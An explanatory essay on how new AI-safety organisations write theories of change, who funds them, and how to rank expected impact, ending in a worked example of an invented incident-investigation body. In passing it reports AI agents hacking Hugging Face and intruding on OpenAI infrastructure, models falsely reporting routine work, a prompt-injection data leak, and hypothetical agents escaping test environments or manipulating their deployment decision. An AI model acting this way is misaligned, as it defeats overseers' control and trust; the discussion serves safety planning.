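# Theories of change for new organisations meant to reduce catastrophic AI risk, and how to rank their expected impact

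## What a theory of change is and who pays for new AI safety organisations

A theory of change sets out the steps by which an organisation expects its work to cause the outcome it wants, and the assumptions behind each step. Charities, aid agencies and foundations have used theories of change since the 1990s to plan and evaluate programmes. People who want to start organisations that make advanced AI less dangerous now write them too, often because a funder has asked for one. The funder must then decide whether the steps would lead to the outcome.

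The outcome here is a lower chance of catastrophe. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Existential risk is the subset that would end or permanently ruin humanity's future. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if societies recovered. People could cause a catastrophe by misusing AI, or AI systems could cause one themselves. The 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research from Open Philanthropy (a large funder now called Coefficient Giving) describes the risk that AI systems could be misaligned, meaning they might pursue goals their developers never intended.

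### The parts of the chain

In the 1990s the Aspen Institute, an American policy institute, ran a roundtable on programmes that tried to improve housing, schools, health and jobs in one poor neighbourhood all at once. Evaluators struggled to tell whether these programmes worked, because no two neighbourhoods were alike, which made good comparison groups hard to find, and because results could take a decade. In a 1995 essay for the institute, Carol Weiss, an evaluation scholar at Harvard, argued that part of the problem was that the people in charge had rarely explained why their activities should lead to the results they promised. If they wrote down each small step and the reason for expecting it, an evaluator could check the early steps years before the final result, and could see where a failed programme had gone wrong.

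Most versions of the method have the same parts, though their labels differ. Inputs are the money, people and access that an organisation starts with. Activities are what its staff do, and outputs are what those activities directly produce, such as reports, trained researchers or software. Outcomes are changes in what other people do as a result. The final impact is the change in the world that justified the effort. Assumptions are whatever must be true for one step to lead to the next.

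MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, is a convenient example. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) repeats figures for it from Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive. The input was a $250,000 grant in 2019 to what was then a student side project. The activity was a summer programme for software engineers, and the first output was a cohort of five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100. The outcome is that over 80% of alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, as MATS reports. The final impact would be a lower chance of catastrophe, but there is no figure for that. Getting from the 80% to that impact requires assuming that many of these people would not have entered the field anyway, and that their work there lowers the risk.

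A mission statement lacks this structure. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. That is a goal, and no evidence could show it to be mistaken. One project in *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on*, a grantmaker's wish list, does have the structure. Analysts work out how a government would enforce a given limit on computing power, which makes the policy proposal more feasible, so governments become more likely to adopt it. A sceptic can dispute a specific step, for instance by showing that legislators reject such proposals for reasons unrelated to enforcement. Funders also have theories of change, though usually less specific ones. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* groups the funder's past successes under visibility (knowing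 what AI systems can do), safeguards, and capacity (people and institutions able to respond).

### Why the method is harder here than in global health

GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, can test most of the steps in its theory of change within a year or two. Its staff can ask recipients what they bought, and researchers can compare villages that got the money with villages that did not.

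An organisation that works on AI catastrophe has no such comparison. The event it wants to prevent has never happened, so there is no base rate for it. If 2035 arrives without a disaster, that fact alone won't show which organisations were worth funding, or whether any were. Feedback on the intermediate steps comes slowly. It took years for MATS alumni to become a visible share of any employer's safety staff, and AI systems change a great deal in that time.

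Experts, funders included, also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In an interview by Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger recalls that his organisation took up AI risk about ten years ago as an unlikely event with very large consequences. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* treats unaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans and indifferent to them, as the default result of current trends and near-certain to cause an existential catastrophe. The strategy is therefore to fund only work that might delay or avert it. A project to make today's chatbots harder to misuse could look excellent to someone with the first view and close to worthless to someone with the second, even if both believe every factual claim in the proposal.

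A poorly run cash charity mostly wastes money, but an AI safety organisation can also do harm by speeding up the technology it considers dangerous or giving false assurance about a dangerous system. Anthropic is the most debated example. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it was not on a path to develop AI safely, and that the two companies have since competed closely at the frontier. People still disagree about whether a second, more cautious developer lowered the risk or intensified a race.

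Evaluators can observe the middle of the chain. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for software developers, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start and gave $36m in November 2025. A leading developer needed outside expertise and a philanthropically funded group could supply it, which is a real outcome. Berger told Smith that this kind of capacity "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has a stake in that claim, and even if he is right, it is still debatable how much, if at all, one useful investigation lowers the chance of catastrophe.

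### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Before anyone examines a chain in detail, funders in this field commonly apply a quicker screen to the problem it addresses. How big is the problem? How little attention does it get? How much of it would more effort solve? Researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, turned these questions into a product:

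*good done per extra dollar = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)*

The factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the units cancel. Neglectedness has a large effect on the result. A million dollars raises spending by a tenth in a field that gets $10m a year, but by a thousandth in a field that gets $1bn. When Smith told Berger that Coefficient was not investing in American democracy, Berger replied that it does fund such work, but doesn't spend more partly because the cause is less neglected than others. Coefficient's technical safety team also applies these criteria to individual projects. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, its junior grantmakers write reviews of the importance, neglectedness and tractability of projects the team might create,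 and that work includes founding new organisations.

The screen is a weak way to rank organisations. Suppose two teams both propose to audit AI companies' safety claims. They get the same scores for importance and neglectedness, because those scores belong to the problem, and tractability is an average over everyone who might work on the problem. The teams differ in whether the companies will let them in, whether the founders can hire, and what they would do in the first six months, but the formula includes none of these. It also assumes that extra resources produce some progress, so even an organisation that would make matters worse gets a positive score. A field can also score high on neglectedness because competent people looked at it and left.

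Grantmakers fill the gap by judging people. Hazell, who spent two and a half years on Coefficient's AI governance team, writes that the job includes judging whether a particular team will succeed, as well as whether its theory of change is sound on paper. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours similarly write in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that performance in the role depends on the ability to judge people and projects.

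### The funders in late 2026

A handful of funders pay for most new AI safety organisations, and one of them is much larger than the rest. The table gives rough estimates for AI safety alone, based on public announcements up to mid-2026. The rows overlap a little because some funders pass money through others.

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $400m | $1bn |
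| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | over $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | none | $250m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35m | $20m–40m |
| Manifund | Donors, partly through individual regrantors | $6m | $6m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Public donations | no recent report | $3m |

Coefficient's total giving, which includes global health and farm animal welfare, passed $1bn in 2025. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that more than $200m of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. By September 2026 Coefficient's total giving was on track for $2bn. The Longview estimate doubles what Longview moved in the first half of the year, so it could easily be off. The OpenAI Foundation, the newcomer, had announced $130m in grants by mid-2026 and planned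 to give $1bn across all its causes in the year. AI resilience, which includes the safety of AI models, is one of its three initial programmes. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September.

The smaller funders matter most when an organisation is starting. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, although it is in a transitional period and payments may be slow. Manifund publishes every application and can pay within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs rounds in which several recommenders assess the same applicants. A founder who needs $5m a year has fewer options, because that sum would exceed the Long-Term Future Fund's yearly budget, use up most of Manifund's, and take about a sixth of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give. In practice, such a founder has to persuade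 Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation, or a donor whom Longview advises. Coefficient accounts for about three-fifths of the 2026 money in the table.

### The money expected from AI fortunes

All of these sums may soon look small. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) estimated in May that about $370bn in new philanthropic assets would soon become liquid, most of it from Anthropic and OpenAI. Berger used her model in his interview with Smith to suggest that if both companies listed their shares and the new donors spent 10% of their assets a year, American philanthropy would gain roughly $40bn annually, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

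That figure covers every cause, and AI safety would get an unknown share. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that it is also a modelled projection, not a commitment. Annual giving depends as much on the payout rate as on the assets. American law requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, and at that rate $370bn would yield $18.5bn. Geneva Global, in *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, expects payouts nearer the bottom of the forecasts than the top, because it thinks these donors will behave like earlier ones. But Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* cites a range from Ransohoff that reaches $100bn a year.

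So far only one of the two listings has happened. Anthropic sold shares at $83 and began trading on 19 November 2026, closing that day at $97.17. Five days later the price fell below $83, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. It fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, then recovered to close at $126 on 4 December, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027 and had cut the valuation it sought from investors to $1.25tn, down from at least $1.4tn, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

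Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112bn at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The same holding would have been worth about $100bn at the November low and about $170bn at the 4 December close. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. Little of this can reach a charity yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The Straits Times reported that certain employees and insiders could sell a portion from the first day of trading, and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* notes that more shares are due for release on 15 December. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the founders' pledges are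 voluntary and that they can withdraw them. A new organisation that budgets for 2027 around this money therefore depends on share prices and on a few people's intentions. A slump in AI stocks would shrink the funds for scrutinising AI companies even if the risk had not fallen.

### Too few people to vet the grants

Several grantmakers say money is no longer the main constraint. In March 2026, Hazell spent twenty minutes on a low-confidence estimate that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time. Together they have more than $1bn to direct in the year, so each would handle an average of $17m to $33m or more. At Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund rejected or left waiting, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them.

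*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, makes the case more strongly. It says a new recruit will probably direct more than $30m in the first year, and that without the hire this money would usually stay unspent for another year. It also says that founders are scarce, but that grantmakers with time to search can find more of them.

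The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was unconvinced. He named five established organisations, including MATS and the evaluation group METR, that he thought could each use another $10m well. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who look into applicants for a month or two and then grant millions, and asked why, if that works, Coefficient finds vetting so hard. Coefficient's side replied that some of these groups want money from other sources, that some further spending would do good but fall below its funding bar, and that its staff cannot recheck every grantee's needs every few months. Moreover, much of the new staff time would go into finding a gap, designing an organisation to fill it and recruiting a founder, which takes far longer per dollar than answering applications.

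Both sides of that exchange have a point, and they are partly talking about different organisations. Funders may need to do little investigation before giving a few million more to a group with a track record. A new organisation has no record, so somebody must spend weeks assessing its founders and plan, and funders lack the time. Coefficient has already closed its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff to create organisations of its own design. Founders who apply uninvited in late 2026 may therefore wait longer for anyone to read their proposals, even if the field has more money than ever before.

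## Deciding whether the problem needs a new organisation

Founders who face a long wait for a funder's answer should first check whether the work needs a new organisation. An existing nonprofit, AI developer, university group or government agency might take it on. Sometimes the work is best left undone. Funders have the same choice, because money that would start a new organisation could instead pay for a new team at an existing one.

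### What a new organisation has to beat

Incident reporting is a useful test case for deciding who should take on a problem. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a recruiting post from December 2025, lists a better system for tracking and reporting AI incidents among the gaps that funders want filled.

An existing nonprofit could probably start soonest. Redwood Research, for example, already has a payroll, a reputation and people whom OpenAI asked to analyse the Hugging Face breach. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for would-be founders, warns that "sometimes joining forces is better" because of returns to scale, existing expertise and relationships, and access to limited resources. Coefficient urges founders to talk to anyone already working on the problem, and will consider pitches for a new team at an existing organisation.

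The drawback is that the host's leaders set the priorities. A group that relies on developers for access to their models may also hesitate to publish something that embarrasses those developers. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and runs a short incubator, says in *Incubator Week* that leaving an important job to found something makes most sense when the employer isn't addressing a problem or structurally can't.

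AI developers have the logs, unreleased models and computing power to investigate a failure, but their investigators would report to the executives whose product had failed. That conflict of interest matters a great deal if the investigation is meant to judge the company, though little if it is only meant to fix a training method.

A university offers reputation and more freedom to publish. It also tends to hire slowly and reward papers, which suits a five-year research question better than an incident that needs an answer within two weeks. Some researchers need only a project grant. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grantees of a £27m programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute.

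Only a government can compel a company to hand over evidence. But Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, says the American, British and European bodies that test advanced models are small teams that need outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. A new organisation might therefore do more good by supplying a regulator with expertise than by trying to do the regulator's job.

Proposals tend to omit the last option, which is to do nothing. Doing nothing is the best choice if someone else will soon do the work anyway, or if the only people able to do it would have to leave more useful jobs.

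A founder can also take these options in sequence. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI programme finds a new home* describes how the European think tank built up a programme on advanced AI and then spun it out as an independent foundation called Arq. Arq's staff had colleagues and a body of work before they had an institution to run. A founder with a sympathetic employer can test an idea this way with much less money and effort than by starting an organisation first.

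### The case for more organisations

The older argument for more organisations is that the field has too few jobs for the capable people who want them. In September 2023 Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wrote that employers in the field were rejecting too many good applicants. He conceded that it is normally wiser to join an existing organisation and help it grow, but he thought existing groups were growing too slowly. He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable people as places, though he admitted that he had no solid method and was relying on impressions from hiring. The low figure covered people who could contribute within a month, and the high one included people who might need half a year and a decent mentor. If he was right, little would be lost when a new organisation failed, because many of its staff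 would otherwise have had no way into the field and could move to a group that survived.

In *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025), Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, argued more broadly that the field gives researchers more status, pay and access than founders, so people who could build organisations go elsewhere. His main evidence was that applications to be a MATS mentor were growing 2.2x a year and applications to be a fellow 1.8x, but the number of researchers deployed was growing only 1.25x. Kidd wanted the field to grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years.

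The growth figures partly support his argument. At 1.25x a year, the field would grow about sixfold in eight years, which falls short of even his lower target of a tenfold increase. Reaching that target would take growth of 1.33x a year, and a hundredfold increase would take 1.78x.

But the figures don't show that a shortage of organisations is the reason. Applications measure how many people want a place, and they rise with publicity, prestige and repeat attempts as well as with talent. Even if there is a surplus of able people, existing groups could absorb it by growing faster, and a new group would not help if the true shortage were of experienced supervisors. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, which could mean that it had run out of room or that most of the newer applicants weren't suitable. The mentor figure is also unreliable. The first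 version of *AI safety undervalues founders* gave 1.5x a year rather than 2.2x. Over three years, 1.5x compounds to 3.4x and 2.2x to almost 11x.

A commenter on the post suggested that someone who only wants to scale the field could instead join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the nonprofit FAR.AI, which can take in large numbers of people. Kidd replied that a great founder would achieve more by starting a research group or training programme, but he offered no evidence beyond his own judgement. He also expects AI to replace or supplement some of the researchers who mainly run experiments, which would make people who can choose questions and build teams more valuable and weaken the case for using new organisations to employ more junior researchers.

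Hobbhahn and Kidd are both founders. Hobbhahn called his piece biased, and Kidd declared a conflict of interest. MATS benefits when there are more employers for its alumni, and Kidd was an adviser to Catalyze Impact, an incubator, when it sought money for its first programme. Founders see applicants whom nobody else sees, so their impressions are some evidence, but they are likely to think that starting an organisation was worthwhile because they chose to do it.

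The view from the funding side is better evidence. Coefficient Giving's head of AI governance wrote in the December 2025 post that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. Coefficient was advertising for recruiters at the time, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. Still, a funder that says it can't find projects to fund is admitting to a problem, and it has since opened a public call for founders, Project Tailwind. Coefficient also lists gaps specific enough to check, including software that would let companies develop and run AI models entirely inside protected computing environments, and policy work in important countries that the field has neglected.

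If new organisations are needed, founding them is somewhat urgent. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund and launched a fund for transformative AI in 2026, points out that large grants to established groups are possible only because someone made small first grants years earlier. If the Anthropic money arrives in 2027 or 2028, the organisations able to use it well will mostly be ones that exist by then.

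A list of specific jobs that nobody is doing makes a stronger case for a new organisation than a count of people looking for work. A founder who can name such a job, and explain why the groups closest to it won't take it on, doesn't need to argue that there is surplus talent.

### Objections and replies

Critics fear that rapid growth will dilute the field. Kidd said he didn't really understand the worry, since funders and training programmes can keep their standards high. A commenter with long experience of selecting grantees answered that some rejected applicants stay around and learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, which makes every signal of quality less reliable. The same commenter thought that MATS cohorts had declined in quality and that half of recent fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk.

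Kidd disputed this, noting that the acceptance rate for fellows had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings and scores on a coding test had risen. The critic replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the process, and that ratings might have risen because more mentors now wanted only machine-learning skill. Kidd largely accepted the second point and saw it as a strength. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had slipped slightly, though the fourth had contained more very weak people. By the end, the two sides disagreed more about what the field needs than about the fellows. A new group that mainly needs engineers can hire from this pool with some confidence, but one that needs people to decide what is worth working on should test for that ability itself.

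Others argue that good ideas are scarcer than founders. One commenter saw little reason to start "the 5th evals company or the 4th interp lab" (groups that test models, and groups that study their inner workings). The commenter thought people should start an organisation because they have noticed a problem everyone else has missed, and that they won't discover one by asking incubators and funders what they want. Hobbhahn answered a similar objection by saying that a new team can spend its first year repeating or extending other people's research and develop its own agenda later. That is a reasonable way to train researchers but a poor reason for a separate organisation, since the people whose work they extend could employ them. Kidd's better reply is that if nobody knows which ideas are good, funders should back many small attempts and expect most to fail.

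It is also unclear who should make the attempts. Another commenter warned that founders must constantly judge what is best with no mentor to defer to and little real-world feedback, and advised people to work in the field first. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should lead research groups, but thought founders of training, advocacy or product organisations might learn on the job. A third person objected that an advocate who doesn't understand the field won't know what to advocate.

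Another objection is that a new organisation is certain to duplicate overheads. Each organisation needs a board, accounts, contracts and a hiring process, and researchers often have little interest in any of these. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one*, by someone who has spent 12 years on operations at young nonprofits, lists governance, basic administration, the rhythm of coordination and the order of hiring as the areas where new groups usually go wrong. If a five-person group needs one full-time administrator and a forty-person group needs four, administration takes up a fifth of the small group's staff and a tenth of the large group's. A fiscal sponsor, an established charity that holds a new group's money and handles its paperwork, can reduce that gap, and Coefficient Giving accepts applicants who use one.

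Other organisations can also fill a gap while the founders are still building. Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau started Coordinal Research in early 2025 to automate AI safety research. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, soon made an early part of their system redundant, and several of their later features appeared in other companies' products. Mehta wound the organisation down in 2026 and concluded that the leading developers and the makers of large agent frameworks build most tools of this kind by default, and faster than outsiders can.

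The opposite mistake is to assume that an empty niche is worth filling. Arkose, a small nonprofit that held one-on-one calls to draw experienced machine-learning professionals into safety research, also closed. A commenter on Arkose's announcement thought that it had been doing a good job and that no other organisation filled its niche. Funders may have made an error, or they may have thought the niche wasn't worth the cost. Founders can at least guard against Coordinal's problem with little effort, by asking the two or three teams most likely to do the work whether they plan to do it within a year.

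### Nonprofit or company

Founders who still want to go ahead must choose a legal form. Apart from access to investors, the main attraction of a company is quick and honest feedback from customers. If nobody buys the product, the founders find out within months. Nonprofits don't get this feedback. One commenter on Kidd's post argued that AI safety nonprofits are instead guided by funders, AI developers and San Francisco Bay Area prestige, and that developers strongly influence this prestige.

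Sales show only that a product is useful to whoever pays for it, and Coefficient Giving warns founders that revenue won't necessarily track the impact they care about. The richest customers for AI safety products are AI developers, who will pay most for whatever makes their models more useful. A company might start by selling training environments (simulated tasks for training a model) that reward models for admitting failure, and end up selling general training data because that is what customers order. A critic of Kidd expected this to happen to many young founders. Kidd knew of only two such companies founded by people from the field, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic answered that the market had only recently become lucrative.

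Another participant in that exchange thought some of these environments would do good. Today's models often give false reports of routine work, so a monitor that flagged every lie would be useless. If developers trained away the routine lies, a deliberate one would stand out. Whether such a company helps therefore depends on which environments it sells, and can't be judged from its sales figures.

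Coordinal planned to be a nonprofit, but grants were slow, and Mehta reported that it had become a company and converted its donations into an agreement to give the funder shares later. In a startup programme, he and the other safety founders learned that investors mostly wanted security software that sits between a model and its users. As a nonprofit, he would have had, in effect, one large funder to convince. He disliked both situations, and he said the months of indecision did harm too.

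One compromise is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as profit. Coefficient Giving will consider funding one but doesn't expect to fund other companies, and it says for-profits add some complexity and delay. The charter gives directors a reason to turn down profitable work that doesn't serve the mission, but the company may still lack customers for work that does.

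BlueDot considers a nonprofit the best fit in many cases, and a company the best fit in the rare cases where the incentive to grow matches the incentive to do good. Two organisations from the same incubator are examples of each. TamperSec makes a secure box for AI hardware that detects physical tampering. Data centre owners already have reasons to prevent theft, so a company makes sense. More Light protects people inside AI companies who report wrongdoing. Its natural customers would be the companies being reported, so it has to rely on donations.

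### Incubators and what became of their cohorts

Incubators give would-be founders a few days or months to find a partner, test an idea and meet funders. The table gives results from Catalyze's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, Seldon Labs, Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* (which quotes Halcyon's founder, Mike McCormick), Future of Life Institute's *2025 grants* and BlueDot. Nearly all the figures come from the incubators themselves.

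| Incubator | Whom it helped | Money raised afterwards | Still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | 11 organisations, winter 2024–25 | About $315,000 by three highlighted groups | At most 9 |
| Seldon Lab | First batch of startups, 2025 | Over $10m | No count given |
| Halcyon Futures | Over 20 organisations in two years | Over $300m | No count given |
| Future of Life Foundation | CARMA, a research group | A general grant in 2025 | CARMA, as of 2025 |
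| BlueDot | 50 participants by November 2026 | Over $10m | No count given |

This is not enough information to calculate a survival rate. Money raised is a poor substitute, because one large investment can make the total high even if a dozen organisations have closed. The totals also overlap. Lucid Computing, which works on AI security, is both in Seldon's first batch and on Kidd's list of organisations that Halcyon helped to launch. CARMA's grant came from the Future of Life Institute, the sister organisation of the foundation that incubated CARMA, so it is weak evidence of what outsiders thought.

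Catalyze is the most informative case because it set targets in advance. It wanted at least 30% of its organisations to raise more than $1m each within a year. Some months after the programme, with the year not yet over, the three groups it chose to highlight had raised about $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000. Most of the groups that named a sum in Catalyze's published list were seeking less than $1m, so the target didn't suit the cohort from the start. Catalyze had hoped to raise $635,000 to run the programme and raised about $130,000.

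The group with $110,000 was Coordinal, which Mehta and Thibodeau had formed from two of the original eleven projects. Mehta told Catalyze that he couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without the programme. If he is right, the incubator made the difference it hoped to make. Coordinal still closed about a year later.

On Manifund, Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked what difference Seldon's programme had made. Co-founder Esben Kran credited it with at least $565,000 of direct investment and with the success of one company's funding round. He also said it had blocked a predatory investor and helped startups become public benefit corporations. The $565,000 is less than 6% of the headline $10m. Seldon Labs also listed drift away from safety-critical problems among the most likely ways its next batch could fail, so even a full count of surviving companies would not show whether the programme had worked.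 Informed people also disagree about how valuable the surviving organisations are. When Kidd named seven that Halcyon had helped, his critic was excited about two, quite negative about one and unsure of the rest.

BlueDot's first incubator week, in 2025, brought seven people to London. BlueDot gave a £50,000 grant to one venture, Exona, which prices the risks of AI models. This test took only five days and one small grant, and the other participants could return to their jobs. A longer programme needs stronger results to be justified, because its participants give up more.

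All these programmes choose people who already want to found something, and some would have done so without help. The fairest comparison would be with applicants who only just missed a place. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week programme for people seeking co-founders, due to open in San Francisco on 3 December with 30 participants. The organisers turned away some strong candidates for lack of space. If they keep in touch with both the participants and these candidates, they could learn within two years how many organisations would not have existed without the programme.

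## Writing the chain from activities to lower risk

It is safer to start from the catastrophe and work back to the activity, because founders often know what they want to do before they can explain how it would prevent a catastrophe. BlueDot's incubator week follows this order. Participants spend Monday modelling, step by step, how a threat could develop. They start on interventions on Tuesday, and by that evening they should have called leading experts on the problem. They write their pitch on Thursday.

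In this invented example, a nonprofit asks for $10m over two years to investigate AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. The probabilities and dates are also made up, but real investigations give some idea of how hard each step would be.

### From a threat to an output

The founders begin by naming one threat scenario. "Humans lose control of AI" is too vague, because it contains no event that anyone could interrupt. Getting more specific can be quick. *Evolution of my AI safety threat models* recounts how its author, who had known about AI risk for four years, realised in June 2025 that they couldn't say concretely what the threats were, and then listed them in about ten minutes. The founders then turn the threat they chose into a sequence of events. *Threat Analysis to Identify Priorities*, a talk published by FAR.AI, takes a scenario in which an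 AI manipulates the decision about whether to deploy it, and breaks it into steps that must all happen before any harm occurs, so an organisation could try to block any one of them.

The incident body's scenario might begin with a developer training AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, by rewarding high test scores. Some agents learn to break out of their test environment to find the answers. The developer fixes the security hole but doesn't change the training. Later it trains a far more capable model in the same way, and that model escapes permanently.

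Next, the founders identify the decision that would change this course and who makes it. Here, the executive in charge of training decides whether to change the training method before the next model. A regulator could in principle force the change, but current rules give regulators little basis for doing so. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share the lessons routinely.

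To decide differently, that executive would probably need good evidence that the training caused the behaviour, and a remedy that doesn't make the model much less useful. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into system factors (training and design), contextual factors (the task, tools and information the agent had) and cognitive errors (mistakes in what it understood or decided). One incident can have several causes, and an investigator needs to know which ones mattered to tell the executive what to change. For example, if a malicious web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, the developer could filter the agent's inputs better, or someone could block the agent from known malicious sites.

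The organisation should therefore produce a report that identifies the cause, tests a remedy and reaches the executive before the next training run. This rules out the more obvious product, a public database of incidents. Ezell and colleagues point out that existing databases depend on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. To find the cause, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system and information about the agent's tools. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases.

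### Assumptions, dates and signs of failure

Each step then needs an assumption, a date and an observation that would show it to be false. The table lists these for the invented organisation, also assuming that its funding arrives in January 2027.

| Step | Estimate | Main assumption | By | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer provides the evidence | 0.5 | Developers will open their logs, models and training data to outsiders who can publish | June 2027 | Every developer with a serious incident refuses or offers only a summary |
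| Investigators find a cause others would miss | 0.6 | The developer's own staff lack the time, skill or incentive to find it | December 2027 | The developer's internal report had already identified the same cause |
| A developer or regulator adopts the remedy | 0.3 | The remedy is cheap enough and ready in time | June 2028 | The developer trains its next major model without it, and no regulator objects |
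| The remedy lowers the risk | 0.1 percentage points | Small incidents and the feared catastrophe share a cause | From mid-2028 | More capable models trained with the remedy still break out |

The assumption about evidence requires more than limited access to a developer's logs. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face breach, but The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the company set the terms. The researchers could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, had six days there, and could cover only one week of an episode that lasted two months. Ajeya Cotra of METR said they learned only on the last day how the agents had organised themselves. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important for judging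 how severe the episode was, but the investigation didn't cover it. A founder who counted this access as "developer provides the evidence" would be marking the step as a success too early.

Investigators also have to be free to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, but it might have done so if the findings had been worse. But terms can improve quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This arrangement involves only one developer and an evaluator with a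 long record, so a new organisation should be cautious about assuming it would get the same terms.

Establishing a cause doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB (2026), the federal board that investigates American transport accidents, issued 74 findings and 50 safety recommendations. Its simulation indicated that suitable equipment would have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Even so, the NTSB judged that a bill in the House of Representatives fell short of its recommendations, and eighteen months after the crash its chairwoman issued a statement about recommendations that were still open. If a long-established board with such precise evidence has to wait this long for action, an AI nonprofit that depended on legislators would be unlikely to see its remedy adopted within six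 months. Most of the invented 0.3 therefore has to come from the developer adopting the remedy.

Dates matter because a step completed after the dangerous systems arrive contributes nothing. The 0.3 must therefore be the probability that the regulator adopts the remedy in time. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in complex systems, warns that standards can take years to develop or change and may lag behind the technology. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, though a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. A founder who thinks dangerous systems could arrive in 2028 should plan for the narrow inquiry first.

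### Multiplying the steps

The invented body's expected effect is the product of the four estimates:

*0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 percentage points = 0.009 percentage points*

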